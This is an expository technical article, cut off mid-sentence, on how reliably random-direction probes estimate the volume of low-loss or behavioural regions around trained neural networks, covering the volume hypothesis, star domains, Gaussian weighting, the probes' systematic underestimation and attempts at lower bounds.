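# How reliable are random-direction estimates of basin size around trained neural networks?

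## What a random-direction probe measures

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Small image classifiers have thousands or millions of weights, and large language models have billions. A setting of all n weights is a point in an n-dimensional space called weight space, and training is a search through that space for a point where the network does its task well. Some nearby settings do about as well as the point where the search stops, and the region they form can be wide or narrow.

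Researchers want to know the size of such regions mainly because of the volume hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training tends to find networks that generalize (do well on data outside the training set) because they fill more of weight space than equally low-loss networks that generalize badly. Measuring a region by counting grid points is infeasible, since even two points per weight make 2 to the power n points for a network with n weights. Researchers usually start at the trained weights instead, move outwards along random straight lines until the network gets worse or behaves differently, and calculate a volume from the distances. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured regions around small image classifiers this way, and later probes build on their formula.

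### Cost and threshold

A probe starts at a point called the anchor and walks until the cost reaches a threshold. The cost is a number computed for every weight vector.

Huang and colleagues applied their threshold to the training loss. For a classifier, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. It is zero when the network is certain and right every time. Their threshold was 0.1, which means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 90% on a typical example.

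The other common cost compares a network with the anchor, and the correct labels play no part. If the anchor gives probabilities p to the possible outputs and the altered network gives probabilities q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) because the logarithm is natural. Suppose the anchor gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the altered network gives 85% and 15%. The divergence is then about 0.011 nats. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, averaged this quantity over a set of inputs and usually set the threshold at 0.01 nats, so a shift of that size on every input would slightly exceed it. This threshold defines a behavioural region, which is much stricter than a region of low training loss because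 two networks can both fit the training data and still behave differently on other inputs. However, the test only detects changes that appear on the chosen inputs. For one language model, Scherlis and Belrose used 20 passages of text, and a change in behaviour that appears on none of them does not add to the measured divergence.

### Three things called a basin

Most of this literature speaks of "basin volume", and the word covers at least three different sets.

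The oldest meaning of "basin" comes from dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which a process ends at the same place. Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, use the word in this sense for physical systems such as packings of grains. For a neural network, the process would be gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly moves the weights a little way downhill on the loss. Checking whether a point belongs to a basin takes a lot of computation. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016) points out that, for energy landscapes, testing a single point requires a full minimisation.

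A low-loss region is the set of all weight vectors whose loss is below the threshold, and checking whether a point belongs to it takes one evaluation of the loss. Huang and colleagues argued that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good solution than of a bad one. They measured the set of nearby points with loss below 0.1 instead, explaining that its volume is efficient to compute. The substitution is sensible, but their argument concerns where training ends up, which the volume of this set does not directly measure.

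The third set, smaller still, is the largest star domain around the anchor on which the cost stays below the threshold. A set is a star domain if the straight line from its anchor to any point in the set stays inside the set. Scherlis and Belrose noticed that Huang and colleagues had left "neighborhood" undefined, and showed that the formula gives the volume of this largest star domain, which they call the local volume.

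An example with one weight is enough to distinguish the three. Suppose the loss is $(w^2-1)^2$ and the anchor is at $w=1$. The loss has minima at $w=1$ and $w=-1$, with a hump of height 1 between them.

- The basin of attraction of the anchor is every positive w, because gradient descent in small steps from any of those points slides down to 1.
- With a threshold of 0.1, the low-cost region has two pieces, one from 0.83 to 1.15 and a mirror image on the negative side.
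- The star domain is only the piece from 0.83 to 1.15, since a walk from 1 to the other piece has to cross the hump.

If the threshold rises to 2, the hump no longer divides the low-cost region, which becomes a single interval from −1.55 to 1.55. The star domain now fills this interval, which includes parts of two basins of attraction. So a low-cost region need not lie within one basin of attraction, and a large one need not mean that the anchor's basin covers much of weight space.

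Other papers define basins differently. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) defines a basin as a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) on which the loss is nearly constant. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) define it as the range of random perturbations over which a model's benchmark scores stay constant. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave its score on a safety benchmark unchanged at a perturbation scale of 0.01. They found that likelihood-based measures change smoothly, with no such plateau, so a threshold on the loss would define a different region around the same model.

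### From distances to a volume

The procedure for a network with n weights is short.

1. Draw a random direction: n independent Gaussian numbers, divided by the length of the vector they form, give a unit vector u with no preferred orientation.
2. Find the first-exit distance r(u), which is how far one can go from the anchor along u before first leaving the region. Scherlis and Belrose use binary search. They start with one distance inside the region and one outside, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval that contains the crossing.
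3. Repeat for k directions. Huang and colleagues used 3,000, and Scherlis and Belrose 100 in most of their experiments.
4. Raise each distance to the power n, take the average, and multiply by the volume of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

If the loss rises above the threshold and dips below it again further out, binary search may find a later crossing instead of the first. Moving outward in small steps is slower but less likely to miss the first crossing.

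The power n in the last step comes from polar coordinates. Take a thin cone of directions around u, with its tip at the anchor. At distance t from the tip, the cross-section of the cone is proportional to $t^{n-1}$, just as a torch beam in three dimensions lights an area that grows with the square of the distance. Adding up the cross-sections from 0 to r(u) gives $r(u)^n/n$. Adding up the cones over the whole sphere of directions then gives

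$$V=\int\!\int_0^{r(u)} t^{\,n-1}\,dt\,du=\frac{1}{n}\int r(u)^n\,du=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^n\big],\qquad \omega_n=\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random directions, Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions), and $\omega_n$ is the volume of the unit ball. The last equality holds because the surface area of the unit sphere is n times the volume of the unit ball. Since $\omega_n$ depends only on the number of weights, it cancels in any comparison between two networks of the same size.

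In two dimensions the formula is easy to check by hand. Suppose the loss around the anchor is a smooth bowl. In a direction where the bowl has curvature λ, the loss at distance x is ½λx², so, as the LessWrong post *Hessian and basin volume* works out, a walk reaches the threshold T at a distance of $\sqrt{2T/\lambda}$. With T = 0.1 and curvatures of 0.2 and 0.05 along the two axes, the region is an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 2. Its true area is 2π, or 6.28. Now probe it in four directions, measured from the long axis:

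| Direction | First-exit distance r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 4 |
| 45° | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 1.26 | 1.6 |

The average of r² is 2.05, and the unit ball in two dimensions is a disc of area π, so the estimate is 2.05π ≈ 6.44. This is within 3% of the true area after four measurements. Averaging the distances before squaring would instead give 6.00.

In a network with a million weights, a first-exit distance 1% longer multiplies the volume by 1.01 to the power of a million, which is about 10 to the power 4,321. Small differences in flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights move) therefore become enormous differences in volume. The longest distance also dominates the average over directions. If the four distances in the table came from a network of this size, the term for the longest would be about 10 to the power 199,000 times the next largest. The other three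 directions would add almost nothing, and the average would be the longest distance raised to the power n, divided by four. Scherlis and Belrose saw this effect in a network with only 4,810 weights, where the final estimate was very close to the largest single sample.

### Regions of infinite size

Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network to read handwritten digits and found that several pixels were never used in the images on which they measured its behaviour. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing an output, so the region extends forever in those directions and its ordinary volume is infinite.

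Their remedy is to weight each part of the region by the probability that a freshly initialized network would land there. Training starts from random weights, often drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If ρ is the density of that distribution and θ is the anchor, the contribution of a direction changes from $r(u)^n/n$ to

$$\int_0^{r(u)}\rho(\theta+t\,u)\,t^{\,n-1}\,dt,$$

which stays finite even when r(u) is infinite, because ρ falls off faster than any power of t grows. The total is then a probability: the chance that a random initialization falls inside the star domain.

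Suppose two weights are each drawn at initialization from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first must stay within 0.1 of the value 1, and the second has no effect on the output. The region of allowed weights is an endless strip with infinite area, but its Gaussian measure is 4.8%, the chance that the first weight lands between 0.9 and 1.1. The second weight can take any value, so it doesn't change the measure, as it should. If the strip is moved to surround the value 3, the measure falls to 0.09%, though the strip is the same width. The Gaussian measure therefore depends on a region's distance from the origin as well as its size. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose work, notes in a later post that one could also centre the Gaussian on the anchor.

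Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They interpret the negative logarithm of this probability as the network's information content, or about 1.2 billion bits.

### Two ways to fall short

A random-direction probe can underestimate volume when its sample misses the few directions that hold most of it. An ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 100 has an area of 314, half of which lies in directions within 0.6 degrees of the long axis. A random draw lands in that range about once in 157 tries. More often than not, a hundred draws all miss it, and the estimate then averages about half the true area. If instead one draw in ten happens to fall exactly along the long axis, the estimate is about ten times too large. The formula is unbiased,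 meaning that it is right on average over endless repetitions, but *Hessian and Basin volume* already warned that practical sample sizes are far too small for that to help. In a real network, missing these directions can make the estimate too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

Random-direction estimates also miss any part of the low-loss region that lies beyond the first exit, however many directions are drawn, because that part is outside the star domain. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, analyse a network with two weights whose output is $w_2w_1x$, so that only the product of the weights matters. If the anchor is (1, 1) and the product can vary by up to 20%, the low-loss region includes a curved band between two hyperbolas that extends to infinity along both axes. Straight lines from the anchor leave the band where it bends, and the paper's formula for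 the reachable part gives an area of only 0.68. A second band, where both weights are negative, computes the same outputs but can't be reached at all. Gaussian weighting would make the measure of both bands finite, but the lines would still reach no more of them.

How much volume the probe misses in this second way for real networks depends on the shape of their regions. Groisman (2026) proved in *The tentacles landscape* that, in a model of coupled oscillators, nearly all the volume of the basins of attraction lies beyond the first exit when the number of oscillators is large, but those basins are not low-loss regions.

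Researchers who know about both shortfalls still disagree about what a probe is useful for. Fan and colleagues hold that it ranks regions well enough, because the differences between the networks they compared are larger than the errors. Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a lower bound on the local volume, which a better choice of directions can raise. A third view, from statistical physics, is that only samplers that move step by step inside the region can be trusted. Examples are the random walkers on springs that Casiulis and Martiniani describe and the random walk through weight space that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* to estimate how many settings of a network reach each level of accuracy.

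## The view that probes rank basins well enough

Ranking two basins by size is easier than measuring either one. If every estimate is too small by about the same factor, the ranking is still correct, and an error of a thousand orders of magnitude doesn't change it when the basins differ by ten thousand. Fan and colleagues defend random-direction probes on these grounds. Their argument is easiest to judge by comparison with the average curvature of the loss, a simpler quantity that random directions measure very well.

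### Average curvature

The Hessian of the loss, written H, is the n-by-n matrix of its second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j tells how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. If the slope at the anchor is zero, a short walk of length t along a unit vector u raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,t^2\,u^\top H u,$$

so $u^\top H u$ is the curvature in direction u. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along n perpendicular axes, and they add up to the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. A random unit vector has, on average, an equal share 1/n of its squared length along each axis, which gives

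$$\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top H u\big]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{n}.$$

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, derived the equivalent result for vectors of n standard Gaussian numbers, which are about √n long and so have an expected curvature equal to the whole trace. They also recovered the Hessian trace of two test functions by fitting parabolas to the loss along random lines. Their estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's method, a standard technique that needs products of the Hessian with random vectors.

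The curvature along a single random direction is usually close to the average curvature. Its variance across uniformly random directions is the variance of the eigenvalues multiplied by 2/(n+2), where n is the number of weights. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 1.9 along half of the axes and 0.1 along the other half. The average is 1, and one random direction typically comes within 0.13% of it. Single directions are less reliable when a few eigenvalues dominate. If one axis holds all the curvature, the standard deviation across directions is 141% of the average. Even then, averaging over 100 directions reduces the typical error to 14%.

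The volume formula averages r to the power n instead, and the same sample can't estimate that average reliably. In the network with two curvature values, a random direction has 50% of its squared length along the flat axes, give or take 0.07 percentage points. The low-loss region is a stretched ellipsoid, and nearly all of its volume lies in directions with about 95% of their squared length along the flat axes. Those directions make up such a tiny part of the sphere that no feasible sample would include one. Missing them has little effect on the average curvature but an enormous effect on the volume, because in a direction with half the usual curvature the walk is only 1.41 times longer, but its term in the average is about 10 to the power 150,000 times larger.

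Random lines also miss rare directions in which the loss falls. Böttcher and Wheeler trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 weights, and found curvatures at the anchor ranging from −16.4 to 5,007.9. The anchor was therefore a saddle point, but it looked like a minimum in plots along random directions. They advise against using flatness in such plots as a measure of generalization error.

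### Poisoned networks

The first evidence that volume rankings carry real information came from networks that researchers had made bad on purpose. Huang and colleagues wanted to know why training avoids solutions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. To produce such solutions, they minimized a poisoned loss:

$$L(\theta)=(1-\beta)\,\underset{\text{training set}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[-\ln p_\theta\big]+\beta\,\underset{\text{poison set}}{\operatorname{mean}}\big[-\ln(1-p_\theta)\big],$$

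where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is small when the network gets the examples in the poison set wrong, and those examples come from the same distribution as the training data. The poison factor β is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero, and it then has a perfect training score and poor accuracy on new data.

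They did this for two problems, the Swiss roll and SVHN. The Swiss roll is a toy task in which a six-layer network separates two classes of points that spiral around each other in a plane. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers, with 531,000 extra images that could serve as poison. For SVHN they used ResNet-18, an image classifier, which labelled 97.1% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training. Both versions reached 100% on the training images, and they shared the same architecture, initial weights and settings apart from β.

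By varying β, Huang and colleagues obtained networks with a range of test accuracies, from 10 training runs on the Swiss roll and 4 on SVHN. The measured volume fell with accuracy for several loss thresholds. On SVHN, the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. The difference in width may still be quite small. The ResNet-18 in another of the paper's experiments has 269,722 weights. For a network of that size, making a region just 9% wider in every direction increases its volume by 10,000 orders of magnitude.

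They also give a reason to expect this ranking that doesn't depend on the volume formula. A classifier divides its inputs with a boundary, and changing the weights at random makes the boundary wiggle. In a network that generalizes well, the boundary keeps a wide margin from the training points, so a small wiggle doesn't change their predicted labels. The boundary of a poisoned network passes close to many training points, some of which sit on small islands surrounded by the other class, so almost any random change to the weights will misclassify some of them. If this is right, the poisoned network's basin is narrower in most directions, and a probe can detect this without sampling a rare direction.

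The test is easy, though, because poisoned training works against ordinary training and produces networks far worse than any a practitioner would normally compare. Huang and colleagues also left open how to define volume correctly when some rescalings of the weights don't change what the network does.

### The method of Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues applied the method to more tasks, mainly to study how volume changes with the amount of training data. Their main tasks were the Swiss roll, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and arithmetic modulo 97. For each measurement, they drew 500 random directions and evaluated the loss 100 times per direction, for a total of 50,000 forward passes over the dataset. They used a training loss threshold of 0.1, except in modular arithmetic, where they used 0.01 because typical losses are much lower.

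Their directions are not uniformly random. They multiplied each random number by the norm (the overall size) of the filter or layer that the weight belongs to, so that large weights move further than small ones. This practice, called filter normalization, comes from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), which introduced it for plotting the loss. A walk then follows

$$W=W_0+c\,(P\circ F),$$

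where $W_0$ is the anchor, P holds the Gaussian random numbers, F holds the norms, ∘ multiplies them entry by entry, and c grows from 0 to 1.

The published volume formula does not correct for this scaling. Using the exit values of c in place of r gives a volume in coordinates where each weight has been divided by its norm. Converting this to a volume in weight space requires multiplying by all n entries of F, which the formula omits. The omission does not cancel when two networks have different norms. The smaller MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so if one copy had norms 1% larger throughout than another, the formula would understate its volume relative to the other's by about 1,000 orders of magnitude. The method therefore ranks regions by their width relative to the size of the weights. That is a reasonable thing to rank, but the volume hypothesis concerns the share of weight space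 that a region fills.

Fan and colleagues repeated the MNIST measurements without filter normalization. Results varied more between runs, but the trends were the same, so the order of the basins by size stayed the same on this task. The size of the effect did change, as the exponent relating the longest distance to the amount of training data went from −0.18 to −0.09.

Several other checks support the ranking:

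- With 50 directions in place of 500, all the volumes were smaller and the trends were the same.
- Lowering the loss threshold tenfold also preserved the trends, though the Swiss roll results became much noisier.
- The trends held for a convolutional network (a design specialized for images), for larger networks and for other training algorithms.
- On CIFAR-10 and modular arithmetic, the exit distances of the networks they compared were so far apart that Fan and colleagues saw no possibility of mistaking the order. On the Swiss roll, changing the threshold could reverse it.

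The agreement between estimates from 50 and 500 directions is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that two samples of ordinary directions give similar results. If most of the volume lies in directions too rare to appear in either sample, the estimates can agree even though both miss it.

Fan and colleagues poisoned their training data by adding incorrectly labeled examples to subsets of 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. This method is simpler than the poisoned loss of Huang and colleagues, because the network trains on the wrong labels as if they were right. Fan and colleagues measured each basin's volume using the loss on the original examples alone. Poisoned networks typically had much smaller volumes, and the difference was already noticeable when the number of mislabeled examples was about 3% of the size of the original training set.

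CIFAR-10 was a partial exception. With small amounts of poison, some runs did not produce a smaller region, which Fan and colleagues attribute to low test accuracy and to numerical error in the volume estimate. Some runs also gave identical volumes, probably because the steps along each line were too coarse. If the 100 steps are evenly spaced, leaving the region at step 51 instead of step 50 adds about 2,000 orders of magnitude to the estimated volume for a network of 235,000 weights. The method can therefore rank regions whose volumes differ greatly, but it has trouble with close cases.

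### Three shortcomings and a reply

Fan and colleagues acknowledge three shortcomings of the probe. It misses anything outside the star domain. It can overestimate the size of a small region if one random direction happens to line up with a rare flat axis. Rescaling a network's layers can also change the measured volume without changing what the network computes.

They mainly reply that numerical errors don't matter in practice if the differences between regions are larger, which "appears to be true" for the networks they studied. They add that the method needs only altered weights and forward passes, and that a local volume may be more meaningful than the volume of the whole region. The whole region can be infinite, and networks in different parts of it can have very different test losses.

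In their example of rescaling, a network with two weights where only the product matters, the star domain around the point (b, 1/b) has the same area for every positive b. They say it is unclear whether this holds in higher dimensions, and in general it does not. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps one star domain onto the other. It also multiplies volumes by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. In the example each layer has one weight, so the volume stays the same. In the MNIST network the first layer has about 168,000 more weights than the second, so a rescaling by 1% changes the volume by more than 700 orders of magnitude without changing any output. Filter normalization removes this problem because the norms scale with the layers. This is the best argument for using it, even though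 the result is no longer a volume in weight space.

The reply about errors and differences is harder to assess because doing so requires some idea of how large the errors are. If network A had a longer first-exit distance than network B in every direction, its star domain would be larger, and we could rank the two without accurate volumes. If A's distance is longer in all of 500 random directions, we can be 95% confident that it is longer in more than 99% of directions. That would be enough to compare most properties, but it may not be enough for volume, because the remaining 1% of directions can hold nearly all of it. In that case, the ranking is right only if the missed volume is similar in the two networks or larger in A. A calculation for basins of known shape can test whether that is likely.

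### Loss curves for language models

Researchers who study language models mostly look at how the loss changes along random lines instead of estimating basin volume. Chen and colleagues, who established this approach, plotted benchmark scores along just one random direction per model because different directions gave nearly identical results. The mathematics of average curvature predicts this agreement when many axes share the curvature. A random line shows what happens in most directions, but it can miss a direction in which performance collapses. When Chen and colleagues used optimization to find the worst direction, keeping the step length the same, even a small move along it destroyed all the capabilities they tested.

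In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights, or changes to them, to matrices with a simpler structure. They used models with 60, 130 and 350 million weights. For each model, they measured the average rise in validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) as the weights moved both ways along 100 random directions, and called this average the sharpness. For small steps, the sharpness is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so 100 directions are plenty to estimate it.

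Shivagunde and colleagues infer that ordinary training ends in a sharper basin than the low-rank methods do. But they report the reverse along the leading singular direction of each weight matrix, the pattern that contributes most to that matrix, so which basin counts as sharper depends on the directions chosen. They also measured how much the loss varied from one random direction to another. At 60 million weights, the variance was about 10⁻⁵ for ordinary training and between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for most of the low-rank methods. The gap had closed by 350 million weights, and they call it a small-scale artifact. These results all come from a single training run per method and size. They did not scale their directions to the size of the weights, and they note that the right normalization for comparing methods is still an open question.

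In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss along the same random direction at successive stages of training. Their main models had 93 and 170 million weights. The curves widened early in training, so they infer that the model moves from sharp regions to flatter ones. They use this to explain why training has to begin with small steps, since large steps in a sharp region make the loss jump. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian also fell sharply, including in models of up to 530 million weights, so the inference does not rest on the random direction alone.

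Their second inference concerns batch size, the amount of text used for each update. Late in training, small batches gave wider curves and large batches reached lower losses. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which the probability of ending in a basin depends on

$$F=L+\frac{\tau}{2}\ln\det H,$$

where L is the loss at the bottom, τ measures the noise in training, and a lower F makes the basin more likely. The determinant, det H, is the product of the eigenvalues, and the volume of a bowl-shaped region is proportional to one over its square root. The theorem is therefore about volume, whereas a random line shows the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. The two can come apart. A bowl with curvatures 1 and 1 has the same trace as a bowl with curvatures 1.9 and 0.1, but the second has 2.3 times the area. The plotted curves support the theorem only if the sum and the product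 move together during training, and the curves cannot show whether they do.

Zhou and colleagues also used the theory to recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training. A model trained this way reached nearly the same loss as one trained with large batches throughout, while using about a quarter of the text. This result supports the schedule, but it does not test whether the widths in the plots track volume.

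*TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well fine-tuning will go, uses random perturbations in much the same way. Its inputs include the average rise in loss over several Gaussian perturbations. It uses this average instead of estimators of the Hessian trace, which the paper describes as unstable and too computationally demanding for large language models. For small perturbations, the two have the same expected value up to a constant factor, so the main advantage is less computation.

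The most direct support for ranking language models by exit distance comes from *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which compares two training algorithms, Muon and AdamW. For 72 models with 30 to 600 million weights, the paper reports the size of perturbation at which the loss on held-out text rises by 0.05 or 0.1 nats. It then compares the resulting ranking with one based on a separate statistic, the margin-to-spread ratio, calculated from the tokens that each model predicts correctly. The rank correlation was 0.83 at both thresholds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A ranking dominated by sampling noise could not agree so well with an independent measure. However, these are typical distances, and the paper does not convert them to volumes, which would require raising them to powers as high as hundreds of millions.

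It is less clear whether such rankings help in choosing a model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.71 between the Hessian trace per weight and scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, across eight models fine-tuned with Muon or AdamW. Flatter models scored higher, but with only eight models the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The loss alone had a correlation of only −0.36. The trace added nothing beyond the loss for choosing a learning rate and batch size that perform well on the fine-tuning task itself.

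## The view that probes give a lower bound that can be raised

Two badly wrong estimates can still rank two basins correctly, but Scherlis and Belrose wanted the volume itself, because they interpret it as the probability of drawing a network at random. They accept that the ordinary estimate is, with high probability, "millions of orders of magnitude too small", but find it useful as a lower bound on the local volume because it is almost never much too large. The largest of several lower bounds is the most informative, and Scherlis and Belrose found a way to get larger ones by choosing the directions better.

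### Why the errors go one way

An estimate that is right on average can still be too small nearly every time. Suppose the true volume is 1, and a method returns 10⁻¹⁰ on almost every run but 10¹⁰ once in ten billion runs. The rare result contributes 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 1 to the average, so the method is essentially unbiased, but a single run will almost certainly give an answer ten orders of magnitude too small.

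Volumes in weight space are too extreme for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Scherlis and Belrose calculate the logarithm of the volume. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If V is the true volume and $\hat V$ an unbiased estimate of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat V\big]\;\le\;\log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V\big]=\log V.$$

In the example, the average base-10 logarithm is about −10, while the logarithm of the true volume is 0. If $\log\hat V$ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap between its average and the logarithm of the true volume is σ²/2. With σ = 100 nats, the gap is 5,000 nats, so a typical estimate is 50 standard deviations too low. Even a larger sample would almost certainly not include a value near the true volume.

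Averaging many directions before taking the logarithm helps only a little, since the longest first-exit distance dominates the average. Scherlis and Belrose express this as a limit. For any fixed set of log-distances $x_i=\log r(u_i)$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{\,n x_i}=\max_i x_i .$$

Once n is in the thousands, a new direction changes the estimate noticeably only if its distance is about as large as the largest so far. The estimate therefore tends to rise as the sample grows. Fan and colleagues note that the absolute volume "almost always increases" with more directions. *Hessian and Basin volume* points out that the typical estimate rises without limit if the region is infinite.

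Large errors in the other direction are very unlikely. A volume estimate can't be negative, so if it were at least a times the true volume with a probability above 1/a, those cases alone would push its average above the true volume. This is Markov's inequality:

$$P\big(\hat V\ge aV\big)\le \frac1a .$$

The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is therefore at most 10⁻ᵐ. An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude, which would hardly be visible on the scale of these measurements, has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

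The same reasoning is familiar in Bayesian statistics. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) applies it to the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its parameters. The paper's term for such an estimate is a "stochastic lower bound". The paper also explains that good upper bounds are harder to get because they require showing that no regions of high probability have been missed, whereas a lower bound only requires finding some. Its own upper bounds start from an exact random sample of the distribution, which is available when researchers have simulated the data themselves. The anchor of a trained network can't replace that sample, because it comes from training, which isn't guaranteed to sample the region fairly.

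Fan and colleagues list as a shortcoming that a lucky direction along a rare flat axis can make a small region look large. Markov's inequality implies that the estimate for that region is still very unlikely to exceed its true volume by much. However, a lucky direction can reverse the ranking of two networks by bringing one network's estimate closer to its true volume while the other's stays far below.

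The guarantee covers only the randomness in the choice of directions. It assumes that each first-exit distance is correct, which is false when a binary search finds a later crossing instead of the first.

### The size of the gap for an ellipsoid

How far the estimate falls short depends on the shape of the region. Scherlis and Belrose analyse an ellipsoid centred on the anchor, which is the shape of the low-cost region when the cost is a quadratic bowl. Let the semi-axes be $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and let $u_i$ be the component of the direction u along axis i. A walk leaves the ellipsoid at the distance r for which

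$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}.$$

Each squared component is 1/n on average. When n is large and no small group of axes dominates the sum, the random differences between components cancel out, and almost every direction gives

$$\frac{1}{r^2}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{R_i^2}.$$

So r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The true volume is $\omega_n R_1R_2\cdots R_n$, which is the volume of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the semi-axes. The harmonic mean of a set of numbers is smaller than their geometric mean unless they are all equal. The estimate from a typical direction is therefore too low for every ellipsoid that isn't a ball.

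Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. The average of 1/R² is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, so a typical direction gives a distance of 1.41. The ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of √10, or 3.16. The estimate from a typical direction is too small by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{3.16}{1.41}\right)^{1000}\approx 10^{352}.$$

The short axes determine almost all of this estimate. Stretching the 500 long axes from 10 to 100 would multiply the true volume by 10^500, but a typical first-exit distance would stay at about 1.41.

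The forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* had already described this problem in terms of curvature. The harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes depends on the trace of the Hessian, whereas the volume depends on its determinant. According to the post, the method in practice tracks something "quite trace-like", and the post's simulations confirmed that the method fails when n is very large.

### Why a larger sample doesn't close the gap

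One might hope that some directions in a large sample come close to the true volume. Whether they do depends on how much single estimates vary. Write A for the matrix whose eigenvalues λ are the values of 1/R², so that $r(u)^n=(u^\top A u)^{-n/2}$. As with curvature, the variance of $u^\top A u$ over random directions is the variance of the eigenvalues times 2/(n+2), which follows from a theorem in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes* (2021). For small fluctuations this leads to

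$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\log r(u)^n\big]\approx\frac{n^2}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{n+2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda]^2}=\frac{n^2}{2(n+2)}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda]^2}.$$

In the example, the eigenvalues have a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.495. The log-estimate then has a variance of about 479 and a standard deviation of 21.9 nats, or 9.5 orders of magnitude. The true log-volume is 37 standard deviations above a typical log-estimate.

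Scherlis and Belrose print this formula with n³ in place of n², which would make the standard deviation about 300 orders of magnitude. A dozen directions would then probably include one that reaches the true volume. With the correct spread, an estimate from 100 directions is typically only about 23 orders of magnitude higher than one from a single direction. Using a million directions increases that gain to about 46 orders, which still leaves the estimate more than 300 orders below the true volume.

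The spread can be much wider if most of the curvature lies along a few axes. Scherlis and Belrose report that the standard deviation in their networks grows in proportion to n. They add that such axes make the underestimation worse, because even more of the average comes from very rare directions.

Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution, the target, using weighted samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that in many large systems the number of samples needed is about $e^{D}$, where D is the KL divergence of the sampling distribution from the target. For a volume estimate, the sampling distribution is uniform over directions, and the target weights each direction in proportion to the volume it contains. Most of the example ellipsoid's volume lies in directions with a first-exit distance of about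 7.1, and D is about 810 nats, so a reliable estimate would need roughly $10^{352}$ directions.

Agreement among the samples is not evidence that there are enough of them. A common check is to calculate the variance of the estimate from the samples and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimate will probably pass this check, and that this size is the same for easy and hard problems. They suggest looking instead at the largest term's share of the sum. A small share doesn't guarantee that there are enough samples, and they construct a case in which it misleads. But a large share is a warning sign, and the largest term does have a large share in the estimate for the network with 4,810 weights.

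### Drawing flat directions more often

Since extra directions add so little, Scherlis and Belrose changed which directions they draw. They start with a uniformly random unit vector u and multiply it by a matrix P, the preconditioner, which stretches the flat directions and shrinks the steep ones. They then walk from the anchor along $v=Pu$, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat v$. This procedure favours flat directions, so each result needs a correction:

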